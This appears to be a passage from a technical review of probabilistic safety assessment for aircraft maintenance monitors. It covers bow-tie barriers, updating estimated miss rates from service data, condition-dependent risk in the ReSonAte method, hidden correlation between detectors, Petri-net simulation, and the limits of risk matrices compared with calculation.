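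The update is probably a little optimistic. Denney and Pai infer that the centre line was obscured in the four of ten operations where the barrier failed, because the barrier can fail only when it is needed. By that reasoning, the barrier was not needed in the other six operations, but they count those as successes. Excluding those six would lower the barrier's integrity to 24/36, or 67%.

The pump monitor shows how the method would work for maintenance. Suppose it detected 27 of 30 seeded faults, and in its first year of service it catches two worn pumps and misses one. Its estimated miss rate rises from 3/30 to 4/33, or about 12%. With the 600-hour inspection, the rate of unnoticed failures rises from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. The airline can make this update only if somebody discovers the missed pump. Otherwise, it records two successes and no failures, and the monitor appears to have improved.

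### Barriers that change with the conditions

A barrier's average performance can hide large differences between conditions. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, let the probabilities on a bow-tie change while the system is running. For a given state *s* of the system and its surroundings, they calculate

rate of the consequence = rate of the threat in state *s* × the probability that each barrier fails in state *s*, multiplied together.

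If the state is uncertain, they average the result over the possible states.

Hartsell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving car. A neural network steers the car, and a radar-based emergency brake acts as a second barrier. The network does worse when a camera is blurred or blocked, and the brake does worse in heavy rain. They estimated these effects from simulated drives, including 300 for one of the barriers. They report a strong correlation between estimated risk and collisions across 600 simulated runs. Each calculation took about 0.3 milliseconds.

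For fault monitors, the speed matters less than the treatment of conditions, which can reveal dependence that averages hide. Suppose each of two detectors misses 5% of worn pumps in temperate air and 30% in humid air, and a fifth of the worn pumps are in humid places. On average, each detector misses

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

Multiplying the averages suggests that both miss 1% of worn pumps. Calculating each climate separately gives

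0.8 × (5%)² + 0.2 × (30%)² = 2%.

The true figure is twice as high even if the detectors are independent within each climate. An airline based on a humid coast would have a joint miss rate of 9%.

The method still assumes that barriers share no failure modes once the state is known, so it captures only the dependence that engineers included as a condition. It also needs plenty of data. Collisions were fairly common in the simulator, but Hartsell and colleagues note that random simulations of a mature system would rarely produce the events that matter.

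Event trees are also limited because each barrier acts once and in a fixed order. In real maintenance, a run of false alerts this month can make staff slower to respond next month. Bieber and colleagues described the maintenance process as a set of agents, such as planners, specialists and mechanics, and intended this model to structure ReMAP's later calculations. Later studies by Lee, Mitici, Bieber and colleagues used agent-based models and Petri nets. In a Petri net, tokens stand for things such as a worn pump, a waiting task or a free hangar slot, and a step such as "replace the pump" can happen only when all the necessary tokens are present. Running the model many times shows how often a pump fails while its repair is still waiting for a slot. Such a simulation can include feedback that an event tree leaves out, but every rule for how a planner behaves is another assumption to check.

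### Risk matrices and calculation

Many safety teams use a risk matrix instead of a calculation. The matrix is a grid with severity categories along one side and likelihood categories along the other. It is quick, people from different departments can use it together, and it works even when nobody knows the precise failure rate.

The main objection to a risk matrix is that its categories are coarse. In Denney and Pai's example, the first relaxation made a runway accident about 1.5 times as likely, but its cell in their five-by-five matrix did not change. A series of such changes could add up to a large one without any single step looking important. Near a boundary, however, a trivial change can move a hazard into a worse category. A matrix also has no rule for combining barriers, so two detectors that miss the same faults look as good as two that fail independently.

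Calculation also has weaknesses. Hartsell and colleagues note that probabilities on bow-ties mostly come from expert judgement and that the data behind them are often insufficient. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on maintenance errors, and several branches of the pump's trees are maintenance errors. If the monitor's true miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20% and the inspection's from 60% to 80%, the rate of unnoticed failures could be anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. That range includes the limit, so a single figure of 7 × 10⁻⁶ would give a false impression of precision. Denney and Pai's prototype has the same problem because it passes only average values through the risk model, though they plan to include the uncertainty.

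They also suggest relying more on ratios between risks than on absolute values. Perhaps nobody knows whether the pump's wear begins at 10⁻⁴ or 3 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, but the rate is the same in the old and new arrangements, so it cancels out of the ratio. The airline needs only the miss rates, which it can measure.

The calculation also helps in choosing what to improve. With less careful inspectors, the new arrangement gives 8 × 10⁻⁶. Training them to notice all detectable wear would lower this only to 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, because the interval between inspections is so long. Inspecting every 300 hours with the same inspectors would lower it to 6 × 10⁻⁶, and halving the monitor's miss rate would lower it to 4 × 10⁻⁶. These differences are too small to appear in a matrix, and the ranking of the three improvements stays the same whatever the pump's true rate of wear.
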